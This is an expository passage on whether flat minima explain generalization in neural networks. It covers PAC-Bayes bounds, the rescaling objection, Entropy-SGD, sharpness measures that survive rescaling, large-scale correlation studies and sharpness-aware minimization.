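Dziugaite and Roy's working hypothesis is that SGD finds good solutions only if a relatively large volume of similar solutions surrounds them. This is a claim about where SGD ends up, so constructing a sharp network by rescaling does not refute it. Read literally, though, the hypothesis rules out no nontrivial minimum of a ReLU network, because every such minimum has infinite volume around it. Dziugaite and Roy give it content by adding that the volume must also lie not too far from the mass of P.

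The memorizing network with a very flat v is also consistent with the theorem. Multiplying v by 10 lets it tolerate noise ten times as large, but also moves it ten times as far from zero. The KL divergence depends on the size of both relative to the spread of the prior, so stretching v cannot drive the divergence to zero. More generally, the true error on random two-class labels is 50%, so a valid bound cannot fall below 50% except with probability δ, whatever the coordinates.

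### The prior replaces volume with probability

A prior distribution has a total probability of 1, so even a region of infinite volume has a finite probability under it. If each weight in the two-weight network has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the infinite strip where w<sub>1</sub>w<sub>2</sub> lies between 0.9 and 1.1, with both weights positive, has a probability of about 1.3%. The far ends of the strip add very little because large weights are improbable.

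If Q is the prior P restricted to the strip, KL(Q‖P) equals the negative logarithm of the strip's probability, or about 4.3. It is the same for (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) because both points lie in the same strip. This measure of flatness does not change under rescaling, but it can still differ between functions.

For a real network, nobody knows how to compute the probability of the whole low-loss region. Dziugaite and Roy instead use a Gaussian Q around one setting of the weights. This Q covers only part of the region, and using it brings back the dependence on scale.

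### A worked example

Let Q have its centre at (1, 1) and a variance of 0.25 for each weight, and keep the standard Gaussian prior. By the formula for Gaussians, each weight contributes

$$\tfrac12\left(0.25 - 1 - \log 0.25 + 1^2\right) \approx 0.82,$$

so the KL divergence is about 1.64. Now multiply w<sub>1</sub> by 10 and divide w<sub>2</sub> by 10 in every network drawn from Q. The centre moves to (10, 0.1), and the variances become 25 and 0.0025. Every draw computes the same function as before, but the KL divergence rises to about 62.9.

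The last column of the table gives the PAC-Bayes bound for 100 training examples, an average training error of 5% and δ = 0.05.

| Centre of Q | Variances of Q | Variances of P | KL divergence | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.25 and 0.25 | 1 and 1 | 1.64 | 20% |
| (10, 0.1) | 25 and 0.0025 | 1 and 1 | 62.9 | 61% |
| (10, 0.1) | 25 and 0.0025 | 100 and 0.01 | 1.64 | 20% |

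The last row rescales the prior P in the same way as Q, and the KL divergence returns to 1.64. Dinh and colleagues mention this invariance. A change of coordinates multiplies the densities of Q and P by the same factor at each point, so the factor cancels in the ratio q/p.

The bound in the second row is still true, because the theorem holds for every Q at once, including a rescaled one. Rescaling can, however, make the bound too loose to be useful. Choosing new variances for Q would not tighten it much, because the distance from the prior's mean alone contributes about 50 to the KL divergence.

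Dziugaite and Roy's search over the prior variance λ would undo much of the increase in the KL divergence in this example. With λ = 62.5 for both weights, the divergence is about 5.5, before adding the penalty for the search. The best λ for the original Q gives 1.61, so a gap of about 4 remains, because no single λ suits both a weight that has grown and one that has shrunk. In a large network, a gap of that size for every pair of weights would make the bound vacuous.

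Transforming the prior is legitimate because it leaves the distribution over functions unchanged. But the coordinate changes that Dinh and colleagues use to reorder minima are built around particular minima, so a standard Gaussian prior in those coordinates would depend on the training data, and the theorem would not apply. A standard Gaussian in coordinates fixed before training gives a valid bound, which may be tighter or looser than the original one.

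In a 2019 workshop talk, Džiugaitė, Roy and colleagues attributed the large KL divergence in almost all applications to a bad choice of the prior P. The second row of the table is a small example, since Q contains the same functions as before and only its fit to P is worse.

### Functions instead of weights

The dependence on scale would vanish if the bound compared distributions over functions directly. Dziugaite and Roy discuss this in their appendix on network symmetries, which the thesis repeats with small changes. A distribution over weights also defines a distribution over the functions those weights compute. Write Q̄ and P̄ for the distributions over functions that come from Q and P. Then

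$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar Q\,\|\,\bar P) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P),$$

and the left-hand side is enough for the PAC-Bayes guarantee. In the two-weight example, rescaling Q does not change Q̄, so the divergence over functions is at most 1.64 in every row of the table. The 62.9 therefore overstates the complexity of the functions by at least 61.

The difficulty is computing the left-hand side, because the space of functions is extremely complex. As a partial remedy, Dziugaite and Roy consider a finite set S of symmetries, such as the ways of reordering the units in a hidden layer. Let Q<sup>S</sup> be the distribution obtained by drawing a network from Q and then applying a random member of S. It gives the same functions with the same probabilities as Q. If every symmetry in S leaves P unchanged, their lemma gives

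$$\mathrm{KL}(Q^{S}\|P) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^{S}).$$

Averaging over symmetries can only reduce the KL divergence, and the reduction is at most log|S|, where |S| is the number of symmetries. Averaging over a swap of two units reduces it by at most log 2, or 0.69. A layer of 600 units has 600! possible orderings, so the limit rises to about 3,200. A reduction that large would be useful for the network of this size on MNIST, whose KL divergence is 5,144, but Dziugaite and Roy considered exploiting so many symmetries intractable. The lemma also would not apply to their final prior, because reordering the units changes a prior centred on a particular random initialization.

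They note that the lemma extends to infinite sets of symmetries, but it cannot cover every rescaling, because no prior over networks with nonzero layers stays unchanged under all rescalings. As in the infinite-volume argument, such a prior would give equal probability to infinitely many separate regions, so its total could not be 1. The inequality between functions and weights still holds for rescaling, but it provides no practical way to calculate the smaller number.

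Dziugaite and Roy instead centred the prior at the random initialization. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019), which develops a scale-invariant definition of flatness from PAC-Bayes, objects that this choice makes flatness depend on scale in an additional way, and reports observing no advantage over a zero mean in deep networks. It also notes that an earlier method, which removed the scale dependence for each weight separately, produced a KL term no better than counting the weights. The newer definition reduces the constant from order h²d to at most order hd, for networks of width h and depth d.

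### Pairing sharpness with a norm

A few months after the objection appeared, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, reached a similar diagnosis and used PAC-Bayes to address it. They rewrite the bound on the average loss of noisy networks as a sum of three terms:

$$\hat L(w) \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\,\hat L(w+\nu) - \hat L(w)}_{\text{expected sharpness}} \;+\; 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\frac{2m}{\delta}\right)} .$$

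Here L̂ is the training loss, ν is Gaussian noise with variance σ² added to each weight, and the prior has mean zero and the same variance. More noise reduces the last term but raises the expected sharpness. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that sharpness controls only one part of the bound and must be balanced against the norm of the weights or, more generally, a KL divergence.

Neyshabur and colleagues tested this with VGG, an image network, trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with true or random labels. A useful measure should be worse for the networks trained on random labels. The sharpness measure from Keskar and colleagues ranked the networks correctly on larger subsets but incorrectly on smaller ones, where the networks trained on random labels were less sharp. Neyshabur and colleagues then varied the noise and plotted expected sharpness against KL divergence. The curves were clearly lower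 for true labels. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, for example, the networks trained on random labels needed larger norms.

In another experiment, they trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. All the networks fitted the correctly labelled images perfectly, but test error rose with the number of random labels. Sharpness alone was again a poor guide to generalization, but among networks with the same expected sharpness, those with higher generalization error had larger norms. On MNIST, the combined measure fell as the hidden layer grew to 128 units, but it could not explain why test error kept falling in larger networks.

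Neyshabur and colleagues credit Dziugaite and Roy with noting the connection between sharpness and PAC-Bayes. However, pairing sharpness with an ordinary norm does not remove the rescaling problem. Rescaling the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) increases the curvature and raises the squared norm from 2 to about 100, so both parts of the measure get worse even though the function stays the same.

### Measures that survive rescaling

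Multiplying the two quantities within a single layer does remove the problem. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, define the sharpness of layer l as

$$\kappa^{l} = \lVert w_l\rVert^2 \cdot \lambda_{\max}(H_l),$$

where H<sub>l</sub> is the Hessian with respect to that layer's weights alone. Multiplying the layer by α multiplies the squared norm by α² and divides the curvature by α², so the product stays the same. In the two-weight network, the first layer's value is w<sub>1</sub>²·w<sub>2</sub>², which is 1 at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1).

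Petzka and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from various initializations and with various batch sizes. A version of the measure that uses the trace instead of the largest eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalization error when computed for the last hidden layer. They then rescaled the layers of the trained networks by random factors between 5 and 25. The new measures did not change, but the correlation for the raw Hessian measures became very weak. The objection therefore matters in practice, because the same functions can show a strong relationship between curvature and generalization error or almost none, depending on how the layers are scaled.

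The measure κ<sup>l</sup> still changes when a single hidden unit's incoming weights are multiplied by a number and its outgoing weights are divided by the same number. Petzka and colleagues define further measures that are also invariant to this rescaling. None of these measures is invariant to arbitrary changes of coordinates.

Dinh and colleagues had themselves suggested a more general approach, measuring the distance between settings of the weights by how much the network's behaviour changes. But they noted that behaviour does not change along a rescaling path, so this distance is zero between different settings on the path. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) follows this approach using the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive a network's predicted probabilities are to its weights. A PAC-Bayes bound links the resulting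 sharpness to test performance. This sharpness is invariant to reparametrization in theory, but the estimate computed in practice is not exactly invariant.

### Raw curvature

Even with these answers, curvature alone does not explain generalization. The same function has versions with eigenvalues of 2, 100 and a million, so an eigenvalue of 2 is no reason to expect low test error. Comparing the raw eigenvalues of two networks also cannot show that one generalizes better because its minimum is flatter, since rescaling either network could reverse which minimum is flatter.

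The PAC-Bayes argument supports a narrower claim, in which flatness means how much noise the weights tolerate relative to the spread of a prior chosen without using the training data. Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST bounds rely on a Gaussian prior over the network's ordinary weights, centered at their random initialization. The same functions could have much looser bounds under a different prior.

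## Whether flatness predicts and causes good generalization in practice

If flatness helps networks generalize, then training that favours flat regions should give lower test error than SGD and should not lead the network to memorize noise. Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues published one such method, Entropy-SGD, in 2017. *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2018) analyses the method in PAC-Bayes terms and tests whether it overfits.

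### Entropy-SGD and its moving prior

SGD lowers the training loss L̂ at a single setting of the weights, w. Entropy-SGD instead maximizes the local entropy around w:

$$F(w) = \log \int \exp\!\Big(-\tau \hat L(w') - \tfrac{\tau\gamma}{2}\lVert w' - w\rVert_2^2\Big)\, dw' .$$

The local entropy is high when many settings w′ near w have low loss. The constant τ sets how heavily high loss counts, and γ sets how quickly distant settings stop counting. At a minimum with loss L<sub>0</sub> and curvatures h<sub>i</sub>, where the loss is quadratic, the integral works out to

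$$F(w) = -\tau L_0 - \tfrac12 \sum_i \log\!\Big(1 + \frac{h_i}{\gamma}\Big) + \text{constant}.$$

Each steep direction thus costs roughly the logarithm of its curvature, much like the precision penalty in the 2017 bound.

To increase this objective, the algorithm takes about 20 steps of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with random noise added to each step. These steps explore the low-loss settings near w. The algorithm then moves w towards the average of the positions visited and repeats the process.

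The connection to PAC-Bayes comes from a version of the bound for losses with a limited range. Leaving out constants, this bound is L̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/τ, where L̂(Q) is the average training loss under Q. For a fixed prior P, the best Q is P reweighted by exp(−τL̂), known as the Gibbs posterior. With this Q, the bound becomes

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\log \mathbb{E}_{w'\sim P}\, e^{-\tau \hat L(w')} .$$

If P is a Gaussian with mean w and variance 1/(τγ), this expression equals −F(w)/τ plus a constant. The weights with the highest local entropy therefore give the lowest bound. But w is the mean of the prior, and Entropy-SGD chooses w using the training data, which is not valid under the theorem.

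The violation matters in practice. On random labels, available implementations of Entropy-SGD quickly reached zero training error, as did networks drawn from the Gibbs posterior.

This is weaker evidence against flatness than it first appears, because Chaudhari and colleagues had shrunk the SGLD noise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which amounts to using a huge τ and examining only a tiny neighbourhood. Dziugaite and Roy calculate that the resulting objective can change about a million to a hundred million times faster than the theory assumed, so it is no longer smoother than the training loss. On two-class MNIST, Entropy-SGD memorized random labels when the noise level, measured as √(2/τ), was 0.005 or below, but not at 0.01, where it still performed well on true labels.

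### A prior that barely depends on the data

Dziugaite and Roy restored the guarantee with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can influence the outcome. A randomized algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>. If such an algorithm chooses the prior, a PAC-Bayes bound still holds, with an added penalty.

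Their variant, Entropy-SGLD, also adds noise when it updates w. If it runs until the distribution of w settles, w is ε-differentially private. With their settings and 60,000 training images, ε is 8/√60,000, or about 0.033. The penalty adds 2ε², about 0.002, to the right-hand side of the bound.

With a convolutional network on two-class MNIST, Entropy-SGLD reached about 2% test error with a bound of roughly 3%. The 2017 bounds on the same task were 16% to 22%. When trained on random labels, Entropy-SGLD did not overfit, even after thousands of passes through the data.

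The 3% bound is guaranteed only if the sampler has converged, and it is hard to measure how close it is. Dziugaite and Roy ran the sampler far past the point where it seemed to settle and saw almost no violations of the bounds, but they still call them optimistic. The noise also raises test error, which was five to ten times that of SGD across their experiments.

Flatness explains only part of this result. Plain SGLD, which has no local-entropy objective, also had almost no generalization error on true or random labels at a noise level of 0.05, though its error rate was fairly high. At equal noise levels, Entropy-SGD fitted the true labels better than SGLD. The local-entropy objective seems to have improved accuracy, while the noise prevented memorization.

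### Ranking thousands of networks

Another approach is to train many networks normally and check whether the flatter ones generalize better. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) varied seven settings, including learning rate, depth and dropout. They gave each setting three values and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. Repeats and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training at the same loss each time, so differences in how well the networks fit the training data could not explain much of the ranking.

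They scored more than 40 measures by Kendall's rank correlation with generalization error, which is 1 if the two rankings of the networks match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Because a measure can score well just by tracking depth, they also averaged the correlation over small groups of networks that differed in only one setting.

| Measure | All networks | One setting varied at a time |
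|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Bound from spectral norms of the layers | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, random noise and weight norm | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Sharpness bound, worst perturbation and weight norm | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Random noise scaled to each weight, no norm | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Worst perturbation scaled to each weight, no norm | 0.484 | 0.516 |

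The sharpness measures, which use the largest perturbation that keeps training error at or below 10%, did best as a group. This supports flatness as a predictor of generalization. It gives less support to the PAC-Bayes pairing of flatness with a norm or KL divergence, because Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference when they removed the norm.

In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues built on this study but objected to the averaging. They argued that a satisfying theory "cannot simply predict well on average", because averages can hide conditions in which the theory always fails.

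They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training-set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN), using ten random seeds for each. They then compared pairs of combinations that differed in one setting. For each comparison, the sign-error is the weighted share of pairs of individual networks for which a measure incorrectly predicts which network has the lower generalization error. Random guessing would give a sign-error of about 0.5. They discarded differences small enough to be noise in the test set, which left 328 of the 4,000 comparisons involving width. A measure's robust score is its worst sign-error over the remaining comparisons.

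All 24 measures they tested had a worst score of 1, meaning that each was wrong with every seed for at least one change in the settings. The 24 included noise tolerance alone and PAC-Bayes expressions that divide the weights' size, or their distance from initialization, by the tolerated noise. Dziugaite's preferred pairing therefore failed this test, as did raw flatness.

PAC-Bayes measures still did comparatively well on part of the data. Most measures failed in most comparisons involving depth, but a few PAC-Bayes measures succeeded in some of them. Noise tolerance scaled to each weight predicted the effect of increasing depth from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all its failures with depth came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. The PAC-Bayes flatness measures were also somewhat robust when Dziugaite and colleagues used them to predict the size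 of the generalization error instead of the ranking. Norm-based measures were better at predicting the effect of the learning rate.

The paper also bears on whether a measure that gives an informative bound causes generalization. In a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, a bound based on the norm of the learned weights can be informative. Multiplying those weights by ten changes the norm but none of the predictions. The norm reflects how the data and the training method interacted, so the bound stops being informative if someone changes the norm after training. Dinh and colleagues made the same kind of change when they rescaled a trained ReLU network. A measure can therefore be useful for networks as training leaves them without causing them to generalize.

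### Rescaling-invariant sharpness in modern networks

These studies used small convolutional networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) studied larger models, mostly transformers, the architecture used in modern language models and many image models. They used adaptive sharpness, which scales each weight's perturbation by the weight's size and so removes the rescaling problem. They did not pair it with a measure of complexity.

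- Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Its correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative.
- They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness did not identify the best ones, and flatter models did worse on altered kinds of images, such as sketches.
- For 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. On one set of unusual sentences, the copies' error ranged from 45% to 95%.

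Many of the ImageNet models had not completely fitted their training data, so they may not have been near a minimum. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept those with at most 1% training error. Sharpness correlated closely with test error among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, but not across different kinds of augmentation. They found no strong positive correlation among the transformers, even those trained with the same augmentation. Sharpness mostly correlated with the learning rate, which can help or harm generalization depending on the task.

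A small model suggests why the right definition of flatness depends on the data. The model is a linear predictor with coefficients β<sub>i</sub> = u<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>, where u and v are the trainable weights. With suitable scaling and simplified data, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the |β<sub>i</sub>|, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest |β<sub>i</sub>|. A small sum is a good sign when only a few inputs matter, whereas a small maximum is a good sign when many inputs matter about equally.

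### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

None of these 2023 studies tested flatness together with complexity, as a PAC-Bayes bound requires. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues did so in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (June 2026). They suspected that earlier studies had lost information by combining both quantities in one formula, so they looked only at pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity. They then counted how often that network had the larger generalization gap, measured in loss. If the measures were uninformative, this contradiction rate would be about 50%.

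They tested 16 combinations of sharpness and complexity measures, and the table shows contradiction rates for three. Curvature at the minimum is the trace of the Hessian, scaled by the size of the weights. Tolerance to large noise is based on the average rise in loss when each weight receives random noise with a standard deviation of half that weight's size. The function norm is the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs.

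| Networks | Curvature at the minimum + weight norm | Tolerance to large noise + weight norm | Tolerance to large noise + function norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 without batch normalization | 49.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without batch normalization | 61.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| WideResNet without batch normalization | 51.0% | 40.0% | 31.3% |
| Four architectures pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 2.1% |

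These results favour the PAC-Bayes notion of flatness, which concerns noise of a definite size, over curvature at a single point. Cheng and colleagues interpret their function norm as a rough approximation to a simplified version of the KL divergence between distributions over functions, which Dziugaite and Roy had considered intractable in its exact form.

It is less clear how much flatness contributes once the function norm is included. For ResNet18 without batch normalization, a technique that standardizes the signals inside a network, the function norm paired with ordinary curvature already had a contradiction rate of 4.1%. The method also leaves out every pair in which one network is flatter but more complex, the cases where a theory would need to specify how flatness and complexity trade off. No combination worked well for WideResNet without batch normalization.

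### Training for flatness

A correlation cannot settle whether flatness causes good generalization. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) comes closer to an experiment because it changes what training aims for. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, cite the 2017 paper among the work linking flatness and generalization, and motivate their method with a bound of a similar shape. With high probability, and under some technical conditions,

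$$L_D(w) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho} \hat L(w+\epsilon) \;+\; h\!\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}{\rho^2}\right),$$

where L<sub>D</sub> is the loss on new data and h is an increasing function. The bound combines the worst loss within distance ρ with the size of the weights relative to ρ. In practice, SAM replaces h with an ordinary penalty on the weights. Each update has four steps:

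1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill.
3. Compute the gradient at that point.
4. Use the second gradient to update the original weights.

SAM lowered test error in every CIFAR experiment that Foret and colleagues ran. With basic data augmentation on CIFAR-100, it reduced a WideResNet's error from 18.8% to 16.5% and a PyramidNet's from 19.7% to 14.6%. Each SAM update takes two gradient computations, so the researchers gave ordinary training up to twice as many passes through the data.

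The method works, but flatness may not be the reason. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks on a task simple enough for proofs. Every input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

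Without bias terms (constants added to each hidden unit's input), all the flattest networks that fit the data generalize, provided there are enough examples. With bias terms, one of the flattest networks makes no errors, but another, equally flat, only memorizes. It has a separate hidden unit for each of its n training examples and outputs zero for everything else, so its error is 1 − n/2<sup>d</sup>, where d is the number of inputs. With the 30 inputs and 100 examples used in the experiments, that is almost 100%.

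The two can be equally flat because, when a network fits the data exactly, the trace depends only on how sensitive its outputs are at the training points, not elsewhere in the input space.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments on networks with bias terms, SAM found a flatter network than gradient descent with weight decay, but that network generalized much worse. They then added a simplified form of layer normalization, which rescales the hidden units' outputs for each example. Some of the flattest networks still only memorize the training data after this change, yet SAM generalized almost perfectly. Some property of SAM other than seeking flatness must have led it to a solution that generalizes.

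This result refutes the claim that low curvature is enough, but not the PAC-Bayes argument. A valid PAC-Bayes bound would almost always be high for the memorizing network, so the bound's KL term would have to be large even though the network's trace is minimal.

In October 2025, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, questioned whether SAM even leads to flatter minima. They trained networks with and without SAM, weight decay and data augmentation, using the same ten starting points and data orders for each condition. One of their measures was relative flatness, developed by Petzka and colleagues to be invariant to layer rescaling; higher values mean a sharper minimum. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

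| Training | Test accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 34.6 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 75.1 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 4,971 |

Mason-Williams and colleagues found that the flattest networks were the least accurate, and they propose that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In a toy task with two rings of points, moving the rings closer together made the minima sharper, although every network still classified the test points perfectly. Sharper networks were not always more accurate, however. On CIFAR-100, weight decay alone made the minima sharper without improving accuracy.

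Part of the CIFAR-10 contrast may come from how closely the networks fit their training data. The reported gaps imply about 100% training accuracy for the baseline and 98% for augmentation with SAM. With the usual classification loss, curvature shrinks as a network becomes more confident in correct answers, so a network that memorizes its training data can look flat simply because it is confident. The study also measures sharpness without a separate complexity term, so it does not test the PAC-Bayes pairing of the two, and neither does the work on modern networks or on the Hessian trace.

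### Dziugaite's later bounds

Dziugaite's work on bounds after 2018 concentrated on the prior. *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2021), by Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, uses part of the training set to choose the prior and the rest to compute the training error in the bound. This split keeps the guarantee valid without differential privacy and can turn a vacuous bound into a nonvacuous one.

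A better prior also reduces how much flatness the bound requires. If the prior's mean is ten times closer to the solution, the prior's variance can be a hundred times smaller for the same distance penalty, and the network has to tolerate only a tenth as much noise in each weight.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), which Dziugaite wrote with Gergely Neu, Mahdi Haghifam and Roy, derives a bound by comparing SGD with an imaginary copy whose weights carry added noise. The bound depends partly on flatness, measured by how much the loss at the final weights changes under that noise. It also depends on the path SGD took, through the variance of the gradients and how sharply they change when the weights move slightly.
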